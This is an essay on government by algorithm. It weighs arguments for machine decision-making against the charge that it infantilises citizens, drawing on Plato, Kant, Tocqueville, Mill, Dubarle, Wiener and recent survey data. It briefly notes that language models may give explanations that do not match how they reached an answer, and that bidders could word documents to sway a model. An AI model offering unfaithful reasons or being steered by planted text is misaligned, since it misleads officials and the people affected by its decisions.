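# Government by algorithm: the case for letting machines make collective decisions, and the charge that it keeps citizens as children

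## What it means to hand a collective decision to a machine

A collective decision is one that binds all members of a political community, such as a law, a budget, a rule on who receives a benefit, or a public contract. Officials, judges and elected representatives make these decisions, and computers now take part in many of them. Some writers want computers to take a much larger part and others object, with arguments on both sides that are older than the computer. Supporters argue that intelligent machines could govern better than people because machines lack the ignorance, partiality and greed that spoil human government. Critics answer that a people under such a government would live like children in the care of someone who knows better, and would lose both its standing as a self-governing people and its ability to govern itself.

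Delegating a decision means letting another party make it. Whoever delegates it may or may not keep the power to take it back. Much of the dispute is about whether they keep that power, and about how much of a public decision they delegate, since it has several parts.

### The parts of a decision

Suppose a city has to choose one of six firms that have bid to rebuild a main road. Somebody must gather the facts, including each firm's price and past work, the traffic on the road and the state of the ground beneath it. Somebody must predict results, such as which firm is likely to finish on time and how long its surface will last. Somebody must choose the aims by deciding how much the city cares about a low price, a durable surface, quiet for residents along the road, or work for local firms. And somebody must issue the binding decision, which commits the city's money, obliges taxpayers to supply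 it and rejects the other five bidders.

A city can give a machine any one of these tasks and keep the rest. The choice of aims is the easiest to give away without noticing. Suppose Firm A scores 90 out of 100 on price and 60 on durability, while Firm B scores 70 on price and 90 on durability. If price counts for 70% and durability for 30%, Firm A wins by 81 points to 76. If the two count equally, Firm B wins by 80 to 75. Software can calculate either result correctly, but whoever set the weights chose the winner, whether that was the council, a junior official or the company that sold the software.

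Even a program that only collects facts affects the result, because it determines which facts reach the committee and in what order. For this reason the philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, defines an algocracy broadly, as a system of government in which computer algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He builds on the sociologist A. Aneesh, who compared algocracies with two older kinds of organisation, markets and bureaucracies. In Aneesh's account, prices constrain what people do in a market, laws and regulations constrain them in a bureaucracy, and algorithms constrain them in an algocracy. Danaher means the word to be as neutral as "democracy", and he is not describing computers that seize power for their own ends. The three kinds can also overlap, so a city hall where the mayor still signs every contract can be a bureaucracy and partly an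 algocracy.

### Rules, trained models and language models

An algorithm is a series of steps that leads from inputs to an output, and a clerk with a pencil can follow one. The word therefore covers machines that work in very different ways, and people who object to "rule by algorithm" often have only one kind in mind.

The simplest way to hand a decision to a machine is to give it a written rule. A city awarding a contract, for example, might program a computer to exclude every firm with unpaid taxes and choose the lowest bidder from the rest. A person wrote the rule, anyone can read it, and a losing bidder can check the result by hand. Its weakness is that it covers only the cases its writer foresaw.

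A model trained on data relies instead on a formula that nobody wrote. Programmers give the computer the records of several thousand past road contracts, including which ones ran late or over budget, and the computer adjusts the numbers in a formula until its results fit those records. It can then estimate the risk that a new bid will run late. Danaher, following the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, divides such systems into interpretable ones, whose workings a person can restate in ordinary language, and non-interpretable ones, which depend on factors too complex for people to follow. The records describe only the firms that won contracts in the past, so if earlier officials favoured their friends, the model has little information about other firms.

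A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is also trained, first on a huge amount of text to predict which words come next, and then to follow instructions. It could read all six bids and write a clear comparison of them, and it can deal with matters no rule-writer foresaw. But it can also make false statements, answer the same question differently on different days, and give reasons that do not match what actually led to its answer. A bidder might even word its documents to sway the model.

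### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

How much a person can still do about a decision is a separate question from which part of it a machine performs. The usual terms for this come from the debate on military drones. Danaher applies them to government, using tax enforcement as his example, and they also fit the road contract.

With a human in the loop, the machine acts only on a human command. The software ranks the six bids when the committee asks, and no firm gets the contract until the committee signs. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The software awards the contract on the closing day, and an official has, say, ten days to cancel the award. With the human out of the loop, the software awards the contract and releases the payments, and nobody at the city oversees or can overrule it.

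Whether a human in the loop keeps the decision in human hands depends on what that person is able and willing to check. People who supervise a machine tend to accept its output without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. An official with forty files on the desk, and a ranking that has usually turned out well, has little reason to open the bids. Checking is harder still when a system is opaque, meaning that the people it affects, and sometimes its own makers, cannot follow why it decided as it did. As Danaher notes, people in or on the loop of such a system may be poorly equipped to second-guess it, whatever their formal powers.

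### Where governments use AI today

Governments already use all three kinds of machine, mostly for parts of decisions. Danaher mentions algorithms that pick out likely tax evaders and a face-recognition system that Massachusetts used to revoke driving licences. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) gives more recent cases. Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the public health insurance for older Americans, covers about thirty million people, and its insurers use algorithms to approve or refuse treatment. In 2025 the federal agency in charge of Medicare set up a programme that pays companies for using AI to reject "wasteful" requests for treatment quickly. In 2023 a Colombian judge became the first to say publicly that AI had helped him with a ruling, and a year later the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom began asking AI for second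 opinions on the plain meaning of words in statutes. A city council in Brazil passed the first law written entirely by AI in 2023, and the French government built a model to help its parliament deal with amendments. By the end of 2024, a fifth of staff in American state legislatures said they used AI.

The Medicare programme shows why it helps to separate the parts of a decision. Officials set the aim of refusing more requests, and the software applies it. Schneier and Sanders point out that the same technology could serve the opposite policy and shorten the wait for necessary treatment. They say people are already governed "with" AI but will not be fully governed "by" it soon. Albania went further, at least in name, in 2025, when it gave an AI system the title of minister and a brief to deal with public tenders.

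### What makes a decision legitimate

Taxpayers who fund a road contract cannot refuse to pay. Legitimacy is what a decision procedure needs to exercise such coercive power rightfully. Political philosophers disagree about where legitimacy comes from.

Instrumentalists hold that a procedure's legitimacy depends on how well it produces good results, such as less crime or greater well-being. Proceduralists doubt that anyone can know the ideal result in advance, so they look for virtues in the procedure itself, such as whether the people it affects can understand what is going on and contribute. Danaher favours a mixed account, which counts both, because the pure accounts each seem to allow something they should not. Pure instrumentalism would let a court treat witnesses cruelly whenever cruelty produced a more accurate verdict, and pure proceduralism would allow a process that plainly leads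 to bad decisions as long as it treated everybody with respect and let them take part.

Suppose the city's software has chosen the road-builders for ten years, and the roads are cheaper and last longer than before, but nobody can explain any of the choices. An instrumentalist counts the results in the software's favour and sees nothing against it. A proceduralist asks what a losing bidder or an angry resident could have found out, and how either could have objected. Someone with a mixed account must say how much better the roads have to be to make up for the missing explanations, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. Danaher concludes that opaque systems threaten the legitimacy of public decisions.

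### The two arguments

The argument for the machines is that they would be more competent and less corrupt than human politicians, who tire, know little about many of the things they vote on, deceive themselves, and sometimes take money. Automated politicians, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman writes in *The Perfect Politician*, do not get tired, are hard to bribe, and have large libraries of information constantly at hand. The city's software evaluates the sixth paving bid as thoroughly as the first, and it has no relatives who could profit from the contract. On this view, a people that rejects better government in order to govern itself accepts worse roads out of pride, and in graver matters poverty and injustice. Lechterman does not accept all of this argument. He doubts that a chatbot could do a politician's work, much of which consists of negotiation, persuasion and judgment.

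Critics can accept that machines would choose well and still object that handing them collective decisions infantilises citizens, or treats adults as children. They may mean any of three things. The first is that it is insulting, because a government that decides for adults on the grounds that it knows better denies their standing as adults, even if it decides well. This is the traditional complaint against paternalism, which means overriding or steering someone's choice for their own good. The second is that citizens who never compare bids, argue over a budget or live with the results of a bad vote forget how to do these things. The third is that people who come to depend on the machine are helpless if it turns bad, whether through a fault, a change of owner or a change of aims. Each charge could be true without the others. The insult would remain even if the machine never made a mistake,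 so good results can't answer it. Researchers can test whether citizens lose their skills. Whether citizens are helpless depends largely on whether they kept the power to take the decision back. Tibor Dessewffy (2026), in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, gives a comic version of the worry when he summarises Elon Musk's predictions, in which people become "pet labradors" to a superintelligence that makes every meaningful decision for them.

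### What people say they want

The most quoted evidence of public opinion comes from a yearly technology survey by IE University in Spain. For *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), the university asked people how they would feel about reducing the number of members of their national parliament and "giving those seats to an artificial intelligence algorithm". As described in the question, the algorithm would have access to the respondent's data in order to maximise the respondent's interests. Across the nine European countries surveyed, 51% were in favour, ranging from 66% in Spain and 59% in Italy to 31% in Britain. In the United States 40% were in favour. In China 75% were, though later accounts, including Lechterman's, give the figure as "over 75%". Support was highest among younger adults, at over 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34, while most of those above 55 were against.

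These figures deserve some caution. The question includes a promise that the algorithm will serve the respondent's interests, which is the point in dispute. It also combines the algorithm with a cut in the number of politicians, which may appeal to people who have no opinion about AI. The proposal covers only some seats in a parliament, though IE University's press release announced that one in two Europeans wanted to replace national MPs with robots. Much of the support was also mild. In Europe, 16% of respondents were strongly in favour and 35% somewhat in favour, and in China the figures were 15% and 60%.

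The published results for this question show two answers for and two against, but no "I don't know", which many people might have chosen. When the same survey offered Europeans that answer to a question about whether Europe should side with the United States or China, 41% chose it. The sample was 2,769 adults in eleven countries, or roughly 250 in each if split evenly. They belonged to paid online panels and were representative only by age and sex. With a random sample of 250, a national figure could be off by about six points in either direction, and a panel of volunteers is less dependable. The European figure of 51% also matches a simple average of the nine national figures, which gives Estonia as much weight as Germany.

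Other answers in the survey seem inconsistent with the headline result. Only about a third of Europeans preferred an AI to a civil servant for deciding on their welfare payments or on a work visa, even though the question began with the statement that AI is often more accurate than humans. The support for giving a machine a seat in parliament was probably partly a judgment on politicians, since it is hard to see why else anyone would trust a machine with that and not with a visa. This reading has some support, as both Europeans and Americans ranked an end to corruption first when asked what would most improve their belief in democracy.

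Later surveys don't show whether support has grown, because IE University writes new questions each year. In its 2019 edition, one in four Europeans preferred AI to make important decisions about running their country, but the wording was different and only six countries appear in both surveys. The closest later question is in *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024), which found that 21.2% of Europeans would trust an app to learn their political opinions and vote for them. The share was 34.8% among those aged 18 to 24 and 8.8% among those over 65. In the same edition, 46.2% accepted AI with human supervision for decisions on who gets welfare and how much, 12.4% accepted a fully automatic process and 41.4% wanted no AI. On parole, 64% opposed any use of AI. Six in ten did not know whether their government used AI in public services, and 86.5% thought governments should get citizens' approval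 before using it.

IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) left out the question about parliament, but it asked 3,010 adults in ten countries to choose between a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes and a flawless AI boss, and 90.3% chose the human. The question was about bosses rather than government, but the answer is hard to square with any general wish to hand authority to machines that perform better. A separate nine-country survey, which Dessewffy described in September 2026, found that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons think AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% gave a neutral answer on the merits of AI or said they did not know.

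## Rulers who know better and citizens kept as children: Plato to Mill

The argument that those who know best should rule is about 2,400 years old. Its most famous version is in Plato's *The Republic*, where Socrates argues that cities' troubles will not end until philosophers govern them. The best-known replies came later, from Immanuel Kant in the 1780s and 1790s, Alexis de Tocqueville in 1840 and John Stuart Mill in 1861. All three were thinking of kings, ministers and civil servants, but Mill imagined a ruler who sees everything and means well, so his objection also applies to a perfect machine.

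### The pilot and the guardians

Adeimantus, one of Socrates' listeners, objects that philosophers would make poor rulers, because most people who keep at philosophy turn into rogues and even the best of them are no use to their city. Socrates agrees that the best philosophers are no use and explains why with a story about a ship. The captain is big and strong, but he is a little deaf, sees badly and knows little about navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, although none of them has learned to steer, and they are ready to kill anyone who says that steering can be taught. They drug the captain, take the ship and help themselves to its stores. They call anyone who is clever at getting them the helm an able seaman, and they call a man who has studied the seasons, the stars and the winds a good-for-nothing.

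Readers usually take the captain to be the people and the sailors to be politicians. Getting hold of the helm takes a different skill from steering, so a city that gives power to whoever wins the struggle for it will probably have a bad pilot. Plato has a low opinion of what the winners know. He compares people who make a profession of following public opinion to the keeper of a huge beast, who has learned which noises calm it and which enrage it, and who calls whatever it likes good. Socrates adds that people who need a government should go to someone able to govern, just as sick people go to a doctor.

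Doctors and pilots, however, serve aims that other people have chosen, such as getting well or reaching a certain port. A pilot can know the winds without knowing where the passengers ought to go, just as someone can be good at comparing bids without knowing how much a city should care about quiet streets. Plato answers that philosophers know the right aims too. He says they have seen what goodness and justice truly are and can frame laws on that pattern, and he compares other rulers to blind men on guard duty. His case therefore depends on such knowledge existing and on there being a way to tell who has it. The second condition seems unlikely to be met, since nobody on board in his story can tell a true pilot from a crank. Plato's pilot also steers whether the others like it or not, while a patient can leave a bad doctor.

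Plato thought rulers needed more than knowledge to stay honest. He hoped character would help, because people with a strong desire to learn have less desire left for money. But he also thought that the most gifted people turn out worst when they are badly educated, and he added rules about property. His guardians, the class that protects and governs the city, may own only what they need. They may not have a house or storeroom that is closed to others. The citizens pay them only enough for a year's expenses, and they live together like soldiers in a camp. Later in the dialogue they also give up private families, and with them the quarrels that people have over property, children and kin.

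These rules are partly meant to keep the guardians from preying on the other citizens, since someone who may not own land has little reason to steal it. McDavid (2026), in *History of Political Economy*, argues that scholars have exaggerated Plato's anxiety about wealth, but admits that the three anonymous reviewers all seemed unconvinced. However anxious Plato was, his ban deals only with greed. A guardian with no money and no family can still want power or honour, or refuse to admit a mistake. The modern claim that nobody can bribe a machine, because a machine has no use for money, descends from Plato's rule and likewise covers only one way in which a government can go wrong.

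Plato pays less attention to what happens to the governed. He says that people do best when reason rules inside them, and that those whose own reason is too weak do better under someone else's. He insists that this is for their benefit and compares it to bringing up children, whom adults control until each child has a ruler within and can go free. But he sets no end to the guardianship of the manual workers in whom he thinks the best part of the soul is weak by nature, and he says that a man of this kind ought to be the slave of the best man. Elsewhere in *The Republic*, Socrates calls the guardians the "watchdogs of the herd". The later critics all objected to keeping adults under permanent guardianship.

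### Kant on immaturity and fatherly government

Kant, who taught philosophy in Prussia under an absolute king, published the essay *What Is Enlightenment?* in 1784. He defines enlightenment as people's emergence from an immaturity they have brought on themselves. Immaturity, for Kant, is the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. People bring it on themselves when they have enough understanding but lack the courage to use it. Another English translation uses "minority" instead of "immaturity", which brings out the legal sense, since the law places a minor under a guardian.

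Kant blames this immaturity on laziness and cowardice, and he admits that it is comfortable to let a book replace my own understanding, a spiritual adviser act as my conscience and a doctor choose my diet. Because so many people prefer this, others can easily set themselves up as guardians. They don't have to seize power, because people give up their judgment a piece at a time to advisers who may be perfectly good. Kant defines immaturity as the inability to manage without a guide, so someone who consults a doctor is not immature if they can still tell whether the advice makes sense.

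Nine years later, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant turned from the people to their rulers. He imagines a government that is as kind to its people as a father to his children, and that treats them as too immature to know what is good or bad for them. They must accept the ruler's opinion of what their happiness is, and depend on his kindness for his wanting them to be happy at all. Kant calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism", because it suspends all its subjects' freedom and leaves them without any rights.

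In other works, Kant calls a state despotic when the same person makes the laws and carries them out, as the Kant Lexicon's *Despotism* entry explains. In this essay, he calls even a kind government despotic because of the purpose of its laws. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004) summarizes his view that the state exists to protect each person's freedom to choose and pursue their own ends, as far as this fits with the same freedom for everyone else. Kant therefore says that happiness must not be the motive for the laws of right. A ruler who makes people happy against their will has taken a decision that belonged to them, even if he chose wisely. A cruel tyrant may cause far more suffering, so Kant's claim that paternal government is the greatest despotism is believable only as a claim about rights.

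The argument works best against laws that manage a person's own life, such as rules about diet or prayer. A road is different, because taxpayers cannot each choose their own, and some will not get what they wanted whatever the city decides. A Kantian who objects to a wise ruler choosing the road-builder has to add that people should share in making the laws that bind them. Robert S. Taylor of the University of California, Davis, argues that Kant's theory requires this, in the form of a representative democratic legislature. Taylor also argues that Kant supported enlightened absolute monarchs throughout his career, as the rulers who would begin the change to self-government.

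### Tocqueville's mild despotism

Tocqueville was a French aristocrat who travelled in the United States and came home worried about what democracy might turn into. In the 1840 volume of *Democracy in America*, he says that five more years of thought have left him just as worried, but about something else, and that the old words "despotism" and "tyranny" do not fit what he now fears. The Roman emperors could take a man's property or his life, and often did. But no ancient ruler had the information or the officials to direct everybody's daily business, and the emperors' tyranny, though terrible for a few, did not reach most people.

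Tocqueville thinks the new power would affect everyone but hurt hardly anyone. He pictures a crowd of equals, each absorbed in small pleasures, family and a few friends, and a stranger to everyone else. Above them stands a government that provides for their security, meets their needs, manages their main concerns and divides up their inheritances. It might as well, he says, spare them "all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living". It rarely forces people to act, but it keeps them from acting by covering society with small, complicated, uniform rules, until the nation is a flock of timid, hard-working animals with the government as shepherd. The government would be like a parent if it prepared people for adulthood, but it tries to keep them in "perpetual childhood".

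Elections would not prevent this, Tocqueville says. People want both to be led and to be free, so they set up an all-powerful guardian and console themselves with having elected it. They leave their dependence only long enough to choose a master. He thinks freedom matters even more in small things than in great ones, because people have to obey in great matters only occasionally but in small ones every day, which gradually teaches them to give up their own will. They vote too rarely for voting to make up for that. Eventually they also lose the ability to vote well, since people who have given up managing their own affairs can hardly be good judges of who should manage them.

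He still thought an elected guardian far better than an unaccountable person or body with the same powers, which he called the worst form of democratic despotism. Rather than weaken the government, he wanted to set other powers beside it: local bodies in which private citizens serve for a time, elected officials, voluntary associations, a free press, and courts that must hear even the humblest complainant. He also defended formal procedures, which impatient democrats dislike, because these procedures slow the strong and give the weak time to get their bearings.

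Tocqueville himself said that this despotism had never existed, so his account is a prediction. Its weakest step is the one from small matters to large ones. A government that inspects the food and keeps the land register may make its citizens passive, or it may leave them more time for the town council. His remedies suggest that he did not think passivity was inevitable, and that much depends on whether people have other public work to do.

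### Mill's good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill rejects the old saying that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed, calling it a "radical and most pernicious misconception". He agrees with the usual objection that good despots are rare, counting ninety-nine who create abuses for each one who now and then reforms one, but his case does not depend on it.

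Mill begins by granting that the despot would make good laws, keep taxes light, see that the courts were just and put the best people in every post. To do this, the ruler would have to be "all-seeing", informed in detail about every office in every district and able to attend to all of it in a twenty-four-hour day, or else able to pick out people who could do it for him. Mill doubts that anyone with such gifts would take the job except in an emergency. He then grants this as well, and the result is one man of superhuman mental energy managing all the affairs of a people whose minds are passive. Mill and Tocqueville both saw lack of time and information as great obstacles to such a government, and these are the obstacles that computers do most to remove.

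The rest of Mill's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A good despot decides every public question and decides it well.
2. His subjects therefore have no say in their common affairs, and the law makes it a crime to disobey him.
3. Apart from a few people who enjoy thinking for its own sake, nobody takes the trouble to understand practical matters without some prospect of using what they learn.
4. People do not care about a country for which they have nothing to do.
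5. So under a good despot most people stop understanding public affairs, stop caring about them, and live for their private comforts.
6. What a government makes of its people counts towards how good it is, along with how well it manages their business.
7. So a good despotism is not the best form of government, even if it manages public business perfectly.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because if management counts as well, perfect management might make up for a passive people. Mill supplies the missing premise by calling the improvement of the people the "principal element" of good government. He had argued in the previous chapter that every institution depends on the quality of the people who run it and watch over it. Good rules of procedure are useless, for example, in a court where witnesses lie and judges take bribes.

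The third and fourth premises are about human psychology, and Mill defends them mostly by example. He says that people who cannot act on public questions know about them the way someone who has never handled a tool knows about a trade. He thinks that sitting in the courts and the assembly made the ordinary Athenian more intelligent than the ordinary member of any other large population, and he finds a much weaker form of the same effect in lower-middle-class Englishmen who serve on juries and hold parish offices. People in such posts have to weigh interests other than their own and decide by a rule other than their own preference. Without this schooling, Mill says, a lawgiver could at most hope to make citizens a flock of sheep nibbling grass side by side. Athens is doubtful evidence, because it differed from other places in many ways besides its courts. The third premise also looks too strong,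 since plenty of people study football or foreign elections closely with no hope of affecting the result.

A defender of the good despot can reply that the despot might educate his people and let them practise. Mill agrees that this would be the despot's best excuse, but he thinks it would end the despotism. Education that trains people's minds makes them want control over their own lives, and he notes that the Jesuits taught the leaders of the French Enlightenment. Mill then supposes that the despot also allows a free press, local self-government and elected councils. Sooner or later, he argues, the public will disagree with the despot. If the despot gives way, he becomes a constitutional king. If he does not, he must either crush the opposition or live in a permanent conflict that he will eventually lose.

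Good intentions can even make despotism worse. A selfish despot may leave people alone once he has provided for his own pleasures, while a well-meaning one insists on showing them how to do their own business better. Mill's example is Colbert, the minister of Louis XIV, whose regulations required the main French industries to use fixed processes.

In the same chapter, Mill also makes an argument about results: people's interests are safe only when they can defend them themselves. He thought the Parliament of his day sincerely wished to help the working classes, yet hardly any leading member doubted that the employers were right about strikes, because the workers had nobody there to argue their side. This is a strong objection to real rulers, who overlook things. It does not apply to the all-seeing despot, who by assumption would have seen the workers' side, so the argument about character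 is the only one of the two that counts against him.

### The three charges against a flawless ruler

We can test the three charges of infantilisation (insult, loss of ability and helplessness) by imagining a ruler who knows every relevant fact, predicts correctly, wants only the people's good and will never change.

The insult of being ruled without being consulted remains in full. Kant makes this charge in its purest form when he condemns fatherly government without denying that the father is kind. Tocqueville makes it in passing when he says that he cares less about whom he has to obey than about having to obey. Mill makes it in his chapter on the vote, where he writes that everyone is degraded, "whether aware of it or not", when others take unlimited power over their lives without consulting them. It is harder to say how much the insult matters. Someone whose child is ill may care more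 about a hospital that works than about the standing of citizens, and none of the three offers a way to compare them.

Rule by software could insult citizens, though a defender of machines might reply that software cannot insult anyone because it looks down on nobody. People would have to put the software in charge, and if some of them did so because they thought the others unfit, the insult would come from them. If the whole people agreed to it and could reverse the decision, they would in effect have hired a manager, which hardly anybody finds degrading. If they could not reverse it, the next generation would have a guardian it never chose.

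Tocqueville and Mill object most strongly that citizens ruled this way lose their abilities, and Kant describes people bringing that loss on themselves. If Mill's psychology is right, a flawless ruler makes the loss worse, because people have less reason to check on a better ruler. But the loss also matters less under such a ruler. Mill cared about it partly because governments depend on able citizens, and a ruler that needs no officials, witnesses or watchful public does not depend on them. His other reason still applies: he thought people whose abilities are growing live better than people who are merely comfortable. He openly prefers active, discontented characters to contented ones. Many people would rather look after their gardens than sit on a committee, and Mill has to say that they are mistaken about their own good. This is awkward for him, because he criticizes rulers who know better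 than their citizens.

The charge of helplessness mostly disappears if the ruler is flawless, because such a ruler never turns bad. Outside the thought experiment, it is the most practical charge. Mill says that in a country at all advanced, a good despot does more harm than a bad one, because he leaves people less able to resist the next. He argues that two generations of mild rule under Augustus, the first Roman emperor, left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against his harsher successor, Tiberius. This case does not prove much, since civil wars had worn out the republic before Augustus took over, but the general point does not depend on it. People who have given up both the power and the habit of resisting are safe only as long as their ruler stays good, and they would need evidence that it will.

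One part of the charge holds even against the flawless ruler. Mill says that the subjects of an indulgent despot could never forget that they enjoyed their liberties "on sufferance", because he could legally take them back at any moment. Kant's ruler likewise wills his subjects' happiness only out of kindness. The complaint is about what the ruler could do, so it applies even if he never does it. Helplessness and insult are hard to separate here, because both come from having no rights that the ruler must respect.

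### Peoples Mill thought unready

Mill did not think that everybody should govern themselves. In an earlier chapter of the same book he says that some peoples must first learn to obey, and that a despot should teach them. He thinks others can obey orders but cannot yet follow general laws, and for them he recommends a fatherly despotism. He calls it a "government of leading-strings", after the straps adults used to hold up small children learning to walk. His examples are the Incas of Peru and the Jesuit missions in Paraguay. He adds that leading-strings are acceptable only as a way of teaching people to walk alone.

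This exception could undermine the rest of his argument. If ignorance justifies a guardian, a supporter of rule by machine can point to how little modern voters know and prescribe a machine until they improve. Mill can answer that guardians must work towards their own dismissal, but he does not say who decides when they should go. In practice the guardian would decide, and would have a reason to wait. Such judgments can also be made badly. Mill himself classes whole nations as unfit based on sweeping remarks about "Hindoos" and "Orientals", for which he gives almost no evidence.

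Mill's exception also conflicts with his psychology. If people acquire political ability only by using it, a government that lets them decide nothing cannot teach them to govern themselves. Mill partly admits this when he says that priestly rule in Egypt and paternal despotism in China brought those nations to a certain point, then halted them permanently by keeping them from acquiring the mental freedom they needed next. All that remains of the exception is the demand that any guardian hand over real decisions along the way instead of promising them for the end. Mill applies a similar standard to emergencies, saying that a free people may accept a temporary dictator only if, like the Greek lawgivers Solon and Pittacus, he uses all his power to remove whatever prevents them from being free.

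### Extra votes for the educated

Mill wanted nearly every adult, women included, to have a vote, but he wanted some people to have more than one. Foremen, bankers, merchants, members of the professions and university graduates might have two or more. Anyone else, however poor, could earn extra votes by passing a voluntary examination. He added that the people with extra votes must never be able to outvote everybody else. The scheme is an early form of what philosophers now call epistocracy, which gives more political power to those who know more.

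Mill saw no contradiction in giving everyone a vote and some people extra votes, though this seems to give Plato half of what he wanted. He thought that having no voice differs in kind from having a smaller one. Everyone has a right to feel insulted at "being made a nobody", he writes, but only a fool takes offence when someone who understands a subject better has more say in it. Those who believe that equal votes express the equal standing of citizens will disagree. For them, extra votes for bankers are also an insult, though a smaller one than exclusion.

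Mill's own chapter on the good despot contains a more damaging objection. The members of Parliament who could not see the workers' side in a strike were mostly educated men, and their general knowledge did not help them see it. Extra votes for employers and professionals would have strengthened the outlook that Mill accused them of. He would also have denied the vote to people who could not read, write and do simple sums, to those who paid no tax, and to anyone who had received poor relief in the last five years. Yet he had just argued that even well-meaning rulers overlook the interests of people without a voice, and few people depended more on the government's decisions than those who lived on relief.

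Mill's limit on extra votes rests on a better argument. People with supreme power, whether they are one, few or many, no longer need to give reasons, because they can have their way without them. He thought people reason best when they are strong enough to make a good argument count but too weak to win without one. This argument applies to an all-powerful majority as much as to a despot, and under it experts could have a great deal of influence as long as they still had to persuade somebody.

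### Citizens who hardly take part

Most people in a large democracy vote every few years, rarely or never serve on a jury, and hold no public office. One vote among millions almost never decides anything, so by Mill's third premise voters have no more reason to study public questions than a good despot's subjects do. If they are already passive, a flawless ruler would take little away from them.

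Mill knew that practice fell short of his ideal. He says that elections are worth little where voters do not care or sell their votes, and that in any community larger than a small town most people can take a personal part only in minor public business. He therefore wanted citizens to serve on juries and in parish offices, and Tocqueville wanted local bodies and associations for a similar reason. Both would have seen low participation as a reason to give people more to do. But their argument supports the democracy they hoped for more than one in which citizens do almost nothing.

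The objection is strongest against the charge about lost ability, since people cannot lose a skill they never had. It is much weaker against the other two charges. Someone who never votes still has a vote that counts, and an election can still remove a government that most people ignored while it behaved well. Mill points out that rulers have to consider the wishes of people who can vote but may ignore everyone else's.

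Mill also has a partial answer on ability. He compares voters to a jury and people without a vote to the audience in the courtroom. The speakers address the jury, so its members hear arguments and have some reason to reach an opinion. On this account, even a vote that decides nothing can teach people something, because candidates have to ask for it. Mill's evidence was Athens and Tocqueville's reports about the Americans. Later researchers tested directly whether taking part changes people.

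## Machines proposed as governors, 1945 to 1976

The first electronic computers made Mill's all-seeing ruler seem less impossible. Within a few years after the Second World War, a friar, a mathematician and a science-fiction writer had described a machine that governs, and economists were already arguing about what information such a machine would need.

### Dubarle's governing machine

On 28 December 1948 the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* published a review of *Cybernetics*, a new book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener about control and communication in animals and machines. The reviewer was Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and philosopher. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, calls Dubarle's review the first account of cybernetics. The review, reprinted in full in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), starts with the speed of the new computing machines. They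 took up more than a hundred square metres, but they could calculate a shell's path in thirty seconds, less time than the shell took to land, while a skilled person needed at least two days.

Dubarle thought a governing machine was possible in theory, because engineers had built some of its parts or soon could. Anti-aircraft equipment predicted where a pilot would probably be a few moments later, even when he knew he was under fire. A chess machine could choose a good move against an opponent. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown how to analyse dealings between people as games. A machine that combined these abilities might collect figures on production and markets, predict what people would do, and pick the state's best move. It might, "for good or evil", make up for the obvious inadequacy of politicians and their usual methods.

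The state would then be the best-informed player in every field and the only one coordinating all the others. Anyone playing against it would have to choose between quick ruin and cooperation with its plan, and the state would never need force.

Dubarle did not expect this soon. He thought collecting and processing so much information would be hard, and keeping the predictions accurate harder still, because people change how they play when they see the results. His example was the previous month's American presidential election, which the Gallup poll had wrongly predicted Harry Truman would lose. As far as he could judge, predictions about a whole society would stay accurate only if most people were too unaware to react, and skilled players could keep them that way, or if people willingly left their decisions to one or a few privileged players. He feared a world state in which the "statistical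 happiness of the masses" depended on deliberate injustice.

Tocqueville and Mill thought an all-powerful guardian would make its people passive. On Dubarle's account, a governing machine works only if its people are already passive, so whoever runs it has a reason to make them so.

His two conditions are too strict, though. If a city predicts how many six-year-olds will start school next autumn, parents have no reason to prove it wrong. Some plans, such as the rule that traffic keeps to the right, work better when everybody knows about them. The difficulty arises in the large part of politics where people can gain by acting against the prediction, as they can in tax avoidance, speculation and elections.

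### Wiener's answer

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener quoted Dubarle at length and partly disagreed with him. He thought the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, since it could not show a thousandth of a person's independent behaviour. He feared instead that some people would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. He also feared that political leaders would govern without the machine, using techniques as narrow and indifferent to people as if a machine had thought of them. He believed that both sides in the Cold War were already doing this when they planned strategy with game theory.

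Wiener thought his own country had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", by which he meant the ability to decide what its purposes should be. He illustrated the danger with two stories. In W. W. Jacobs' *The Monkey's Paw*, a father wishes for money and gets it as compensation for his son's death at the factory. Wiener likened the paw to a machine that cannot learn, because it does exactly what people ask for. He likened a machine that learns to the angry spirit that a fisherman releases from a bottle in the *Arabian Nights*, because nothing obliges it to make the decisions its owners would have made or would accept. In either case, he wrote, people who put their responsibility on the machine will find that it comes back to them. He would let a machine decide people's conduct only if they had first examined how it works and knew it would act on principles they accept.

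Wiener's dismissal of independent machines as too crude was reasonable given the equipment of 1950, but it has aged badly. His own story of the spirit in the bottle goes further than his reply to Dubarle, since a learning machine could do harm that none of its users intended. His point about users does not depend on the equipment. He also applied it to government offices, armies and companies, which he called machines of flesh and blood. He thought that if people serve in them only as cogs, it makes little difference that no metal is involved. Critics who forget this will compare machine government with an ideal official rather than with government offices as they actually work.

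### Asimov's Machines

The American writer Isaac Asimov (1950), in *I, Robot*, imagined machines governing well. In the book's last story, "The Evitable Conflict", set in 2052, four great computers called the Machines direct the world's economy, one for each region. War, unemployment and famine have ended. The Machines obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. In the preceding story, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin says that a robot would make the best possible civil executive, because it would be incapable of tyranny, corruption, stupidity or prejudice.

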